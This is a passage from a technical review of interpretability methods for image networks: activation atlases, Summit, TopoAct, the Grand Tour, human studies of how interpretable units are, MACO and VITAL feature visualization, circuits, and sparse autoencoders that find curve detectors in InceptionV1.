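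Together, these results are good evidence that the network represents a held fish differently from a free one, but weaker evidence that it needs the hands to recognize a tench. Summit calls its diagrams "attribution graphs", but it never computes a channel's effect on the class's logit. A channel gets a high count by firing strongly, and a hand detector will do that in photographs full of hands whether or not it helps the network choose "tench". The influences don't show whether it helps either, because Summit keeps only the largest contributions, which will rarely include a connection that suppresses a channel.

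Hohman and colleagues ran into this problem. Five channels in mixed3a and mixed3b fired strongly for irrelevant reasons whatever the image showed. One responded to the image's frame. These channels had looked important for many classes, so the team removed them and recomputed all the graphs. One could test the tench result directly by covering the hands in the photographs and measuring how far the logit falls.

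### Other classes, and what single channels leave out

For each layer, Summit also includes a UMAP map of the 1,000 classes, based on their channel counts. "Horsecart" lies near machines such as harvesters and snowplows in the early layers, moves close to bison and oxen in the middle layers, and returns to the machines at the end. The graph for "horsecart" includes channels for people, spoked wheels and horses' bodies. The graphs for "black bear" and "brown bear" share many channels in mixed4c but later diverge into separate detectors for black and brown fur and faces, so color seems to distinguish the two classes, as it would for most people.

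The number of channels in a graph also varies. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large ones, while "drum" has many smaller ones. For "zebra" and "green mamba", a few channels already dominate in the middle layers. Hohman's team suggested that a network might be able to make some classifications there, before the last layer, but did not build such a classifier.

One drawback of returning to single channels is that a polysemantic neuron may be included in the graph for cars because it detects car bodies, but be illustrated there with a cat's face. Summit shows several different visualizations of each channel and the ten photograph patches that activate it most, which should help. But the patches come from the whole dataset, so they may also show a feature unrelated to cars.

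The graphs also don't show which channels fire together. Suppose half the photographs of a fish show hands and the other half show open water. The graph would contain channels for both, and a reader couldn't tell that they never occur in the same image. The graphs also don't show where in the image each channel fired, because Summit keeps only the maximum over all positions. An atlas preserves combinations of channels at one position but loses the connections between layers, which Summit shows.

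### Grouping activations before flattening them

*TopoAct*, which Archit Rathore and colleagues at the University of Utah first posted in December 2019, keeps whole activation vectors, as the atlas does. Its objection is to averaging activations that happen to be close on a flat map, since flattening may have brought together activations that were far apart. It uses a method from topology, the mapper construction, which works in four steps:

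1. Give every point a single number. The function that does this is called the lens.
2. Divide the range of the lens into overlapping intervals.
3. Cluster the points in each interval, using their distances in the original space.
4. Draw one node per cluster, and connect two nodes if their clusters share any points.

Take points scattered along a circle of radius 1, and let the lens be the distance from the lowest point.

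| Interval of the lens | Part of the circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | Bottom | B |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | Left and right sides | L and R |
| 1.2 to 2 | Top | T |

The intervals overlap, so B and T each share points with both L and R. The connections make a loop, B–L–T–R–B, which preserves the shape of the circle. If we had flattened the circle onto a vertical line and averaged the points at each height, the left and right sides would have merged. Their average would lie in the middle of the circle, where there are no points.

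For InceptionV1, Rathore's team used one random activation from each of 300,000 images. The lens was the length of the activation vector, which measures how strongly the layer responded overall. They divided its range into 70 intervals that overlapped by 20%, 30% or 50%, and clustered the activations in each with DBSCAN, which Carter's team had also tried. They then averaged each cluster and drew the average the same way as an atlas cell. With this lens, each connection joins clusters from neighboring intervals. A fork means that activations in one cluster at one strength belong to separate clusters at another.

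### Forks and loops

In mixed4c, one fork starts from a cluster of 381 activations whose most common classes are "rugby ball", "Indian elephant" and "wig". One branch leads to the legs of dogs and horses, and the other to pictures that resemble distorted human faces. Photographs of rugby players contain both legs and faces, which helps explain the odd mixture of classes. In mixed5a, another fork separates the faces of birds from those of mammals.

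The loops seem to connect different parts of similar animals. One loop in mixed4d passes through fur, noses, ears and eyes, mostly in dogs and foxes. Another, in mixed5a, connects the faces, bodies and legs of birds.

The same method worked on other networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs, a fork between horses and deer appeared only in the last layer, which suggests that the network doesn't clearly separate them until then. In the language model BERT, one fork separated uses of "in" for time from uses for place.

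The team checked whether flat maps would have revealed the fork between legs and faces. The fork's activations were scattered across both the t-SNE and UMAP maps of the layer. The team also used principal component analysis (PCA), which projects points linearly onto the plane that preserves the most variation. PCA on all 300,000 activations showed no fork. PCA on only the fork's activations placed the two branches along different directions, and PCA on about 86,000 activations from the surrounding region also separated the fork's activations from their neighbors.

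*TopoAct* concludes from this that the fork is real. The check does show that the activations form groups in the original space, but mapper had selected them for that reason. The evidence would be more convincing if the fork reappeared in a new sample or with different settings. Rathore's team acknowledged that they had no reliable way to choose the settings, that the stability of the graphs needed more work, and that users might adjust the settings until they saw what they wanted.

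Averaging the activations in each cluster also remains a problem. DBSCAN can put two dissimilar activations in one cluster if a chain of intermediate activations connects them, and some clusters contained thousands of activations. The examples come from fairly small clusters, whose averages are easier to interpret.

### How a flat map exaggerates or hides clusters

There is now stronger evidence for the objection to flattening than there was in 2019. To see why, we need to know how t-SNE decides which points are neighbors. It gives each point i a set of probabilities, one for every other point j:

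p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points, and σᵢ is a scale that t-SNE adjusts for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbors. t-SNE then moves the points on the plane until their positions there give similar probabilities.

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. With points 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart between clusters, adding 100 changes the squared distances from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, and the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. Points in the other cluster were twice as far away as points in the same cluster and are now only 1.5% farther away, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps.

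Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that a map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. They also built such a dataset from measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was almost indistinguishable from that of the real data. UMAP put the clusters in different places but made them look just as distinct. The maps exaggerated how separate the groups were, but they correctly showed which cells were most alike, because the order of each point's neighbors was the same in both datasets.

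Clusters can also disappear. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one more point at their average. In so many dimensions, the new point was closer to most of the others than they were to each other. It became the nearest neighbor of nearly every other point, and the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE map. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point, though several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably. The team chose these points to disrupt the maps, so the experiment shows that such failures are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

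Their result about outliers may matter more for ordinary data. They proved that t-SNE can't place one point extremely far from the rest, however unusual it is. In a sample of 5,050 users of a financial service, t-SNE mixed the 50 who had committed fraud with the others, while PCA kept most of those 50 apart. A class activation atlas generally uses t-SNE, so a strange activation could similarly end up in a cell of ordinary ones, where averaging would hide it.

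Positions and distances are unreliable too. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the sizes and relative positions of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP maps need not match those in the original space. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), a class seemed to be split in two by another class in one UMAP run, but not in a second run on the same data with the same default settings.

A better algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) proved that for almost all possible patterns of which points are neighbors, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbors close and other points apart grows with the number of points. Two or three dimensions are therefore not enough in general. But almost all of these patterns are essentially random, unlike a network's activations, so we can't infer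 from the proof how badly a particular atlas distorts its layer.

### The case for using the maps anyway

de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, defend such maps as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. The 21 authors, who include one of UMAP's creators, compare the maps to microscopes and telescopes because they can reveal things that nobody was looking for. In their own work, a map of scientific abstracts revealed clusters of retracted papers. They also point out that clustering requires subjective choices and arguably distorts the data even more, since it usually forces every point into a separate group. This applies to k-means more than to mapper, which lets clusters overlap.

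This seems the right standard for an atlas. The baseball patch was a test of this kind, but the smooth paths across the map are still only suggestive.

### Following activations from one layer to the next

Another fault of the atlas is that its layers don't line up. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that similar features appear in random places on the maps of two layers, and that atlases of two slightly different networks are hard to compare. Summit partly avoids this by starting each layer's map of classes from the layout of the previous one, so we can follow "horsecart" through the network. TopoAct can display the graphs of several layers side by side, but its team left tracking a fork between them to future work.

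In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) instead used the Grand Tour, a technique from 1985 that slowly rotates the points in their original space and animates their projection onto a flat screen. Each frame is a linear projection, so a point halfway between two others appears halfway between them, and a small change in the data makes only a small change in the picture.

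The team demonstrated the benefit on a network learning to recognize handwritten digits. It suddenly learned the digit 1 after 14 passes through the training data and the digit 7 after 21. In a suitable linear projection, the points for those digits visibly moved while the others stayed almost still. In the t-SNE and UMAP maps, all the points moved, which made the change hard to notice.

Linear projection also showed how a second network confused types of clothing. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most points near its edges, so the network usually confused only two of the three at a time. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, so the network sometimes confused all three. UMAP grouped the shoes correctly but couldn't distinguish two-way from three-way confusion.

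To align layers, the team used the fact that any matrix of weights A can be written as

A = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and Vᵀ are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ only stretches or shrinks along the axes. Suppose a layer multiplies both of its inputs by −1. If we animate this by moving every point in a straight line to its new position, the whole cloud collapses through the center and comes out on the other side. But the layer has only turned the cloud by 180 degrees. Since the Grand Tour rotates the data anyway, it can absorb both rotations and animate only the stretching. With the layers aligned in this way, the team could trace the separation of shoes from other clothing back to the fifth layer.

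These were small networks with ten classes. The team wrote out each convolutional layer as a full matrix. In InceptionV1, the matrix between mixed4c and mixed4d would have about 10 billion entries. More efficient methods exist, but the team also said networks with parallel branches, such as those in InceptionV1's modules, needed further research. They recommended t-SNE or UMAP for finding clusters when precise geometry matters less.

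Li and Scheidegger later combined the two approaches to study InceptionV1. Their UMAP Tour, the source of the result about people holding fish, uses UMAP to reduce each layer to 15 dimensions instead of two, then displays them with the Grand Tour. For one of the later modules, adding dimensions reduced UMAP's own measure of error until there were about eight, so a flat map of that layer loses structure that a few more dimensions would preserve. To align two layers, the program finds the rotation that brings their points closest together.

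The same procedure can align two different networks. InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 both had regions for dogs, food and vehicles, but only InceptionV1 had a distinct cluster of electronics, buildings and clothing. Like Karpathy's map, the UMAP Tour displays the photographs rather than the features they share.

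## Wider and larger vision networks

Later image networks have wider layers than InceptionV1, more layers, or a different design. Widening the layers made atlases more useful relative to pictures of single neurons. Greater depth and the switch to transformers caused more problems, because the optimized pictures no longer made sense.

### Atlases of narrow and wide layers

Gilboa and Gur-Ari used activation atlases to study how a layer's width, meaning its number of neurons, affects what a network learns. They trained small convolutional networks and made atlases of the last layer before the class scores, using every training image and a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The narrow and wide networks in each comparison were about equally accurate, so accuracy can't explain the differences between their atlases.

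| Training images | Widths | Accuracy (narrow, wide) | Details that stood out only in the wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 20 and 2,048 | 99.0%, 99.0% | Closed 4s, looped 2s, crossed 7s |
| MNIST, shifted sideways | 20 and 2,048 | 96.0%, 96.8% | How far each digit had moved |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 64 and 2,048 | 83%, 82% | Colors of cars, direction horses face |

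The shifted digits are the most convincing case, because we know in advance what the map should look like. Gilboa and Gur-Ari moved the digits sideways by up to 27 pixels, and pixels that left the image on one side came back on the other. A shift of 28 pixels would restore the original image, so the possible shifts form a circle. In the wide network's map, the digits of each class formed a ring, and a digit's place on the ring matched its shift. The narrow network's map did not clearly show the shift.

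Pictures of single neurons, by contrast, became less readable as the MNIST network widened. In the narrow network they were about as readable as the atlas cells, but in the wide one they no longer looked like digits. Gilboa and Gur-Ari saw no sign that a few of the 2,048 neurons in the wide layer behaved like the 20 in the narrow one. Many neurons in the wide layer fired for each image, so its activations were not sparse. Gilboa and Gur-Ari concluded that the layer spreads its information over all its neurons, so that each one holds less of it.

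That is a good argument for drawing combinations of neurons, though the comparison was somewhat unfair to single neurons. Gilboa and Gur-Ari drew a random selection of them with the atlas objective, which rewards an image for exciting the target without exciting anything else. If an ordinary image excites half of a layer's neurons equally, the cosine between its activations and any one of those neurons is 1/√10, or 0.32, in a layer of 20, but only 1/√1,024, or 0.03, in a layer of 2,048. To isolate one neuron in the wide layer, the optimizer has to move much further from ordinary images, which could account for some of the strange pictures.

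They also made two atlases as controls. One used the raw pixels of the digits instead of activations. It separated the classes less well and showed none of the finer groups. The other came from an untrained network and had no clusters or recognizable pictures, although images of similar colors lay near each other. This control shows that the atlas method doesn't produce recognizable pictures from just any network.

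### Whether the extra detail is useful

A network can classify a horse as a horse without representing which way it is facing. Gilboa and Gur-Ari suspected that such details would help with a new task, and they tested this without using pictures.

In one experiment, researchers first trained networks to predict how far a digit had moved, a task with 28 possible answers. To keep the number of weights about the same, the networks ranged from one hidden layer of 2,000 neurons to 20 layers of 250. The researchers then retrained only the last step of each network to recognize the digit. Accuracy on the original task hardly depended on width, but accuracy on the new task was much higher in wider networks.

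Most of that rise came before the width reached 784, the number of pixels in the image. At that width, the retrained network did only as well as a simple linear classifier on the raw pixels. Narrower layers may just have been too small to let all the information through. Above 784, the improvement was slower, but the network's features were better than the raw pixels.

A second experiment used photographs of aquatic mammals, fish and flowers from CIFAR-100. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks to tell the three groups apart, then retrained the last step to distinguish the 15 classes within those groups, such as beavers and dolphins. Wider layers again helped with the new task and made no difference to the original one.

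Part of the gain may come simply from the layer's size. A wider layer gives the retrained step more inputs, and even random features can become useful if there are enough of them. A wide network with untrained features would be a natural control for this. In the digit experiment, the narrow networks were also much deeper, so width wasn't the only difference. Still, the atlases led to a specific prediction about wide layers, and the results of a separate experiment matched it. Most observations from the InceptionV1 atlas lack this kind of support.

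### Extremely wide layers

Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not expect atlases to keep improving indefinitely as networks got wider. In theory, if a network is wide enough and its weights are scaled in a certain way, training barely changes each activation. Its atlas should then look like that of an untrained network, which was unreadable.

It may seem odd that a network can learn anything this way. But suppose that a layer has a million neurons with activations of around 1, and that each has a weight of 0.001 in some class's logit. If training raises every activation by 0.001, the logit rises by

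1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1

No neuron has changed noticeably, yet the network's answer may be different.

This example also suggests a way around the problem, which Gilboa and Gur-Ari proposed but left to future work. The last step uses only as many directions in the layer as there are classes. With ten classes, we could reduce each list of a million activations to its components along those ten directions, where training may have changed a lot, and make the atlas from those. Such an atlas might lose details like the color of a car, since computing the class scores doesn't require them. The last step's weights also change during training, so what the network has learned may lie along more than these ten directions.

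All of this is a theoretical expectation. The widest layers drawn as atlases had 2,048 neurons, twice as many as the widest main layer of InceptionV1, and their atlases were better than those of narrow layers.

### Comparing two models

Gilboa and Gur-Ari could compare atlases by eye because their networks had ten familiar classes and differed greatly in width. Researchers developing a model usually want to compare two versions that differ only slightly. Carter and colleagues hoped atlases would one day give these researchers richer feedback than an error rate, but wrote in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* that existing atlases were inadequate for this.

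Maps of different networks are hard to compare, partly because neurons have no fixed order. If we train the same network twice from different random weights, channel 55 in one version may be unrelated to channel 55 in the other. UMAP also lays out each map separately, so differences in layout may not reflect differences in what the networks learned. The UMAP Tour partly addresses these problems with an alignment procedure, but it displays photographs instead of feature visualizations.

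Carter's team also pointed out that an atlas doesn't show how activations are built from parts. A few hundred neurons can combine in exponentially many ways, and the atlas stays manageable by showing only combinations that occur in its sample. But a reader can't see which neurons two cells share or imagine what a new mixture would look like. This limitation should matter more in wider layers, where more combinations are possible. The team "vaguely" suspected that matrix factorization could help but did not know how.

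### Whether larger networks are easier to interpret

There was some reason to hope that larger networks would have clearer neurons, because a network with more neurons can give each feature its own neuron instead of making several features share one. The unreadable neurons in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide layers suggested otherwise, but those networks were small and had few classes.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with people in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They randomly selected 84 units, usually channels, from each of nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Two of the nine were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.

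Participants saw nine strong examples and nine weak ones, then chose between two new photographs. The 18 examples were photographs in one version of the task and feature visualizations in the other. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. Later work used the same task to compare neurons with learned directions.

People shown photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and two of them, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues tested them, and they helped less in more accurate networks. People did best with feature visualizations on InceptionV1 and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images.

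The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of each unit's range. When the team drew them from the 99th percentile, which is still a strong response, accuracy fell sharply for people shown example photographs and almost to chance for those shown feature visualizations. People had learned to recognize what activates a unit most strongly, but could predict little about its ordinary behavior.

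The experiment provides only indirect evidence about atlases because it tested single units. An atlas cell starts from the activations that ordinary images produce, so the focus on extremes may affect it less. But the cell is still a feature visualization, and feature visualizations were the weaker kind of example throughout the experiment.

### A flaw in the test, and a newer one

Some participants could answer without understanding the unit. If the nine images that don't excite a unit all show corn, and one of the two new photographs also shows corn, the other must be the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps. They kept the images that don't excite the unit but replaced the images that excite it with photographs from the middle of its activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit.

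| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 83% | 80% |
| With uninformative examples | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |

Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of the two networks reverses once we subtract what people could score by elimination, but neither ranking is reliable.

 

Suppose that people either understand a unit and answer correctly, or answer by elimination and score as they did with uninformative examples. The share of cases they understood is then (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5%, for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer. Under this assumption, the two networks are about equally easy to interpret. The control shows that small differences in the earlier scores mean little, but it doesn't overturn the main result that newer networks were no easier to interpret.

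Colin's team then designed a test that participants could not pass by eliminating a wrong answer. It used directions learned by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons, which makes it closer to an atlas than the earlier test was. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that activated the direction, and heatmaps of where it responded. Some then clicked where they expected a response in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

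The team compared six vision transformers. Two had learned from ImageNet's class labels. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that others adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median scores for clicking were:

| Network | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
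| ViT-B | Class labels | 86 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a network of the same size trained on labeled images, and the results from the written descriptions were similar. Size doesn't seem to explain the lower scores, since ViT-B did better than the smaller ViT-S. Features that responded to a small, definite part of the image were easier to understand, and networks with more such features scored higher. The test may somewhat favor the networks trained on labels, because the team chose features that mattered for classifying ImageNet photographs, which those networks had learned to do.

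Colin and colleagues found no significant link between a network's scores and its performance on other tasks, but six networks are too few to rule one out. Their result on confidence is more relevant to atlases, because people felt surest of their descriptions for DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. A researcher who finds an atlas full of meaning could be overconfident in the same way.

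### Whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

A feature visualization could look sensible and still excite a neuron through activity in earlier layers that differs from what photographs produce. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for this in InceptionV1. They optimized a picture for each class, ran it through the network, and compared its activations in every layer with those from photographs of the class. The similarity score is 1 if the picture's activations resemble the photographs' as much as the photographs' resemble each other, and 0 if they resemble them no more than those from photographs of other classes do.

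For roughly the first two thirds of the network, the scores were close to 0. In those layers, activations from an optimized cat image resembled those from real cats no more than activations from airplanes or pizzas did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is a little broader than their tests support. They optimized these pictures for a single number at the end of the network, which leaves activations in the earlier layers almost unconstrained. The picture in an atlas cell has to match the direction of a layer's whole list of activations, so its activations in that layer should be closer to those of real images, but the layers before it are still unconstrained. Running the same check on atlas cells would show how serious the problem is for atlases.

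The team also proved that a picture of what excites a neuron most can't guarantee much about its other responses. For example, two neurons might respond to an image's brightness with values from 0 to 1. Both give 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one, but the first jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the image is slightly gray, while the second stays near 0 until the image is almost white. Feature visualization produces the same white picture for both. For a medium gray image, one neuron gives nearly 1 and the other nearly 0, so any single prediction must be wrong by about half the range for at least one of them, and always guessing 0.5 would have about the same maximum error.

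Geirhos and colleagues proved versions of this for neural networks in general and for several simpler kinds of function. The proofs concern guarantees, so they don't establish how often the pictures mislead in practice. The researchers also altered networks so that their feature visualizations showed any image the researchers chose, even the Mona Lisa, with almost no change in accuracy. They advise using the pictures for exploration, combined with photographs and other methods, rather than as confirmation.

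### Making the pictures work in deeper networks

For many newer networks, the more basic problem was that the pictures had become unreadable. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, traced this to too much fine detail. Any image is a sum of waves, with broad ones for large light and dark areas and narrow ones for texture. The 2017 method favors broad waves, but in deep networks the optimization still fills the image with narrow ones. The team found far more fine detail in pictures made for a vision transformer than in photographs, but did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

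Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. The new method, MACO, therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases:

image = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up to make an image. The optimizer can't change the strength of each wave, so it can't add extra fine detail. MACO also needs only two kinds of disturbance during optimization, random cropping and noise, while the older method used about ten.

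Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on 174 people. Each participant saw pictures for a class and then two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and had to choose the copy that would activate the class more strongly. People did significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 method, which was not significantly better than having no pictures. The vision transformer remained harder to understand than the two convolutional networks.

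MACO can also visualize directions and reproduce given activations, as an atlas requires. Fel's team used it to invert activations from a late layer of a vision transformer and to illustrate CRAFT's concepts for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet50. But natural-looking images aren't necessarily faithful to the network, and the team acknowledged that showing a network's stranger features may require images without the Fourier magnitudes of ordinary photographs.

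*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes a picture whose activations have the same distribution as those of reference photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. The references can be members of a class or image patches that excite a neuron. For each channel, the method sorts the activations of the picture and of the photographs and matches them in order. If a channel has activations of 7, 6 and 6 in the picture but 8, 2 and 0 in the photographs, the method pushes the picture toward 8, 2 and 0. This discourages the repeated eyes and snouts that fill many older pictures. For neurons inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that affect the target, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in a picture made for a beak detector.

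To measure how recognizable the pictures were, the team used a separate CLIP model to classify them. The table shows how often its top prediction was correct.

| Network | Real photographs | VITAL | MACO | 2017 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% |

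In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also received higher ratings and more accurate descriptions than the others. The improvement is large, but it is harder to interpret because VITAL has the advantage of using reference photographs. If those photographs all show dogs, a picture with matching activations will probably look like a dog, whatever the network uses to recognize one. VITAL would probably also do well on the check that Geirhos's team proposed, because it optimizes something very similar to what the check measures. For ViT-L-16, its pictures were even easier to recognize than real photographs, so recognizability can't be the same as accuracy about the network.

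In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) propose one procedure for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers.

### What an atlas would cost

An atlas of InceptionV1 took several hours at most, but newer methods take longer per picture. Görgün and colleagues report 23 to 28 seconds per picture for MACO. For VITAL, they report about 40 seconds for a class and two to three minutes for a neuron inside the network. If one machine made the pictures one after another, an atlas with 400 cells would take about three hours with MACO and 13 to 20 hours with VITAL, based on its time for neurons inside the network.

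That is practical for one layer, but less so for every layer of several models, or for an atlas that draws new pictures whenever the reader zooms in. Zimmermann's team had to adjust the settings separately for each unit, because settings that suited InceptionV1 failed on other networks, and each batch of pictures took between two and 90 minutes. Much of that time went into making the pictures for a unit differ from each other, which an atlas doesn't require.

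Testing the results on people is expensive too. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running their task on all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

### Circuits: a return to single neurons

Carter, Schubert and Olah, who had worked on the atlas, took a different approach in an essay they wrote with three others and published a year later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* argued that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network. It proposed studying individual neurons and weights instead, even if that took thousands of hours, much as biologists had begun to study cells once they had microscopes.

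The essay makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues call speculative. The first is that networks consist of understandable features, which are directions in a layer and often single neurons. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their main example is a family of neurons in mixed3b of InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at its own angle. Besides looking at pictures, the team tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that they respond at the expected angles and not to straight lines or sharp corners. If we rotate an image that excites one of the neurons, it gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next angle starts. The weights from earlier curve detectors are arranged in the shape of a curve. The team also set the weights by hand, based on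 their understanding of the circuit, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

An atlas offers nothing comparable for any of its cells. A circuit also consists of connections between layers, which an atlas leaves out. But the circuits approach covers very little of the network at a time, and polysemantic neurons make it much harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.

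The third claim could also help researchers compare models. Olah's team found curve detectors in every serious vision network they examined. If all vision networks have them, researchers could match two networks feature by feature without aligning two maps.

This work still uses an activation atlas to illustrate the essay's three claims. According to its caption, the atlas shows part of the space that a network's features can represent. It serves as an overview, while the evidence for the curve detectors comes from neurons and weights.

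### Atlases in the study of CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of CLIP whose image network was a ResNet-50. According to the summary in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), some of its neurons respond both to images of something and to text with a similar meaning. One responds to Spider-Man, and others to emotions or regions of the world. The team also found that CLIP uses text in an image to classify the image, so written words can change its answer.

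According to the study's list of contributions, Carter made "multimodal activation atlases" during the initial investigation to understand how CLIP's representations were arranged. Carter also made atlases of neurons, which may have helped the team decide how to display them. But Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron by looking through the images that most excited each neuron. Goh and colleagues organized their article around such neurons, but the list does not indicate that they did so because the atlases had failed.

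## From averaged activations to separate features

A cell in an activation atlas might show fur, grass and a blurred background without separating them. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues thought this limit was hard to overcome in two dimensions.

Suppose a layer has three independent features (fur, grass and blur), each on or off. They make eight possible mixtures. Ten such features make 1,024, more than the 400 cells of the smaller atlas in the team's notebook. A list of the features would need only ten entries, and a reader could use it to imagine mixtures that never occurred in the sample. For example, someone who knows that a layer detects fur and water can ask how it would respond to wet fur, even if no cell shows it.

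A flat map also can't keep all related mixtures together. Each of the 1,024 mixtures has ten others that differ from it by a single feature, but a cell in a square grid touches at most eight other cells. So some mixtures that differ by only one feature, such as blur, must end up apart, whatever algorithm makes the layout.

Carter's team compared the atlas to common words, but later in the same article they called it an alphabet. They imagined an artist using it as a palette, dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it. The comparison to words seems more accurate, because a cell that shows a tree may also contain sky and blur, and the artist would paint those too. Single neurons don't make a good alphabet either, because many are polysemantic.

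### How a sparse autoencoder looks for the parts

Matrix factorization finds a few groups of neurons that fire together. A sparse autoencoder looks for many more parts, usually more than the layer has neurons. It has two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation, and another learned constant:

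x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilt x. The second penalizes active features, so most features stay at zero for any one input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this loss on a language model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They included the length of dᵢ because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

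In a toy example, a layer has two channels, an autoencoder has three features, and all the constants are zero. A photograph of a tennis ball produces the activation (3, 4).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | (0, 1) | (−1.5, 1) | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tennis ball | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |

The decoder reconstructs the activation exactly: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Fur at 3 and grass at 4 would also give (3, 4), but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ, so training favors the tennis ball feature. A catalog of neurons would show two polysemantic channels and no tennis ball detector.

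This preference relies on the assumption that few things are present at once. If the photograph had shown a furry dog on grass, the autoencoder would have wrongly identified a tennis ball. Such coincidences should be rarer in a layer with hundreds of channels. The penalty also makes every active feature a little too weak. With λ = 0.1, the loss in the example is lowest when the tennis ball's activation is 4.95.

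### Curve detectors between the neurons

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of the network, the last of them mixed3b. Each autoencoder had two to eight times as many features as its layer had channels. Each ImageNet training image supplied activations from ten positions, and each autoencoder trained on a total of 5 billion activations. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, activate the network only weakly, so Gorton sampled the strongly activated ones more often.

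The curve detectors were a good test because the circuits researchers had already measured how these neurons respond to artificial curves. The neurons leave gaps between the angles they cover. When Gorton repeated the measurement, some of the learned features closely matched known neurons, while others responded to curves at the missing angles. The network evidently represents those angles through combinations of neurons, which researchers had missed by studying neurons one at a time.

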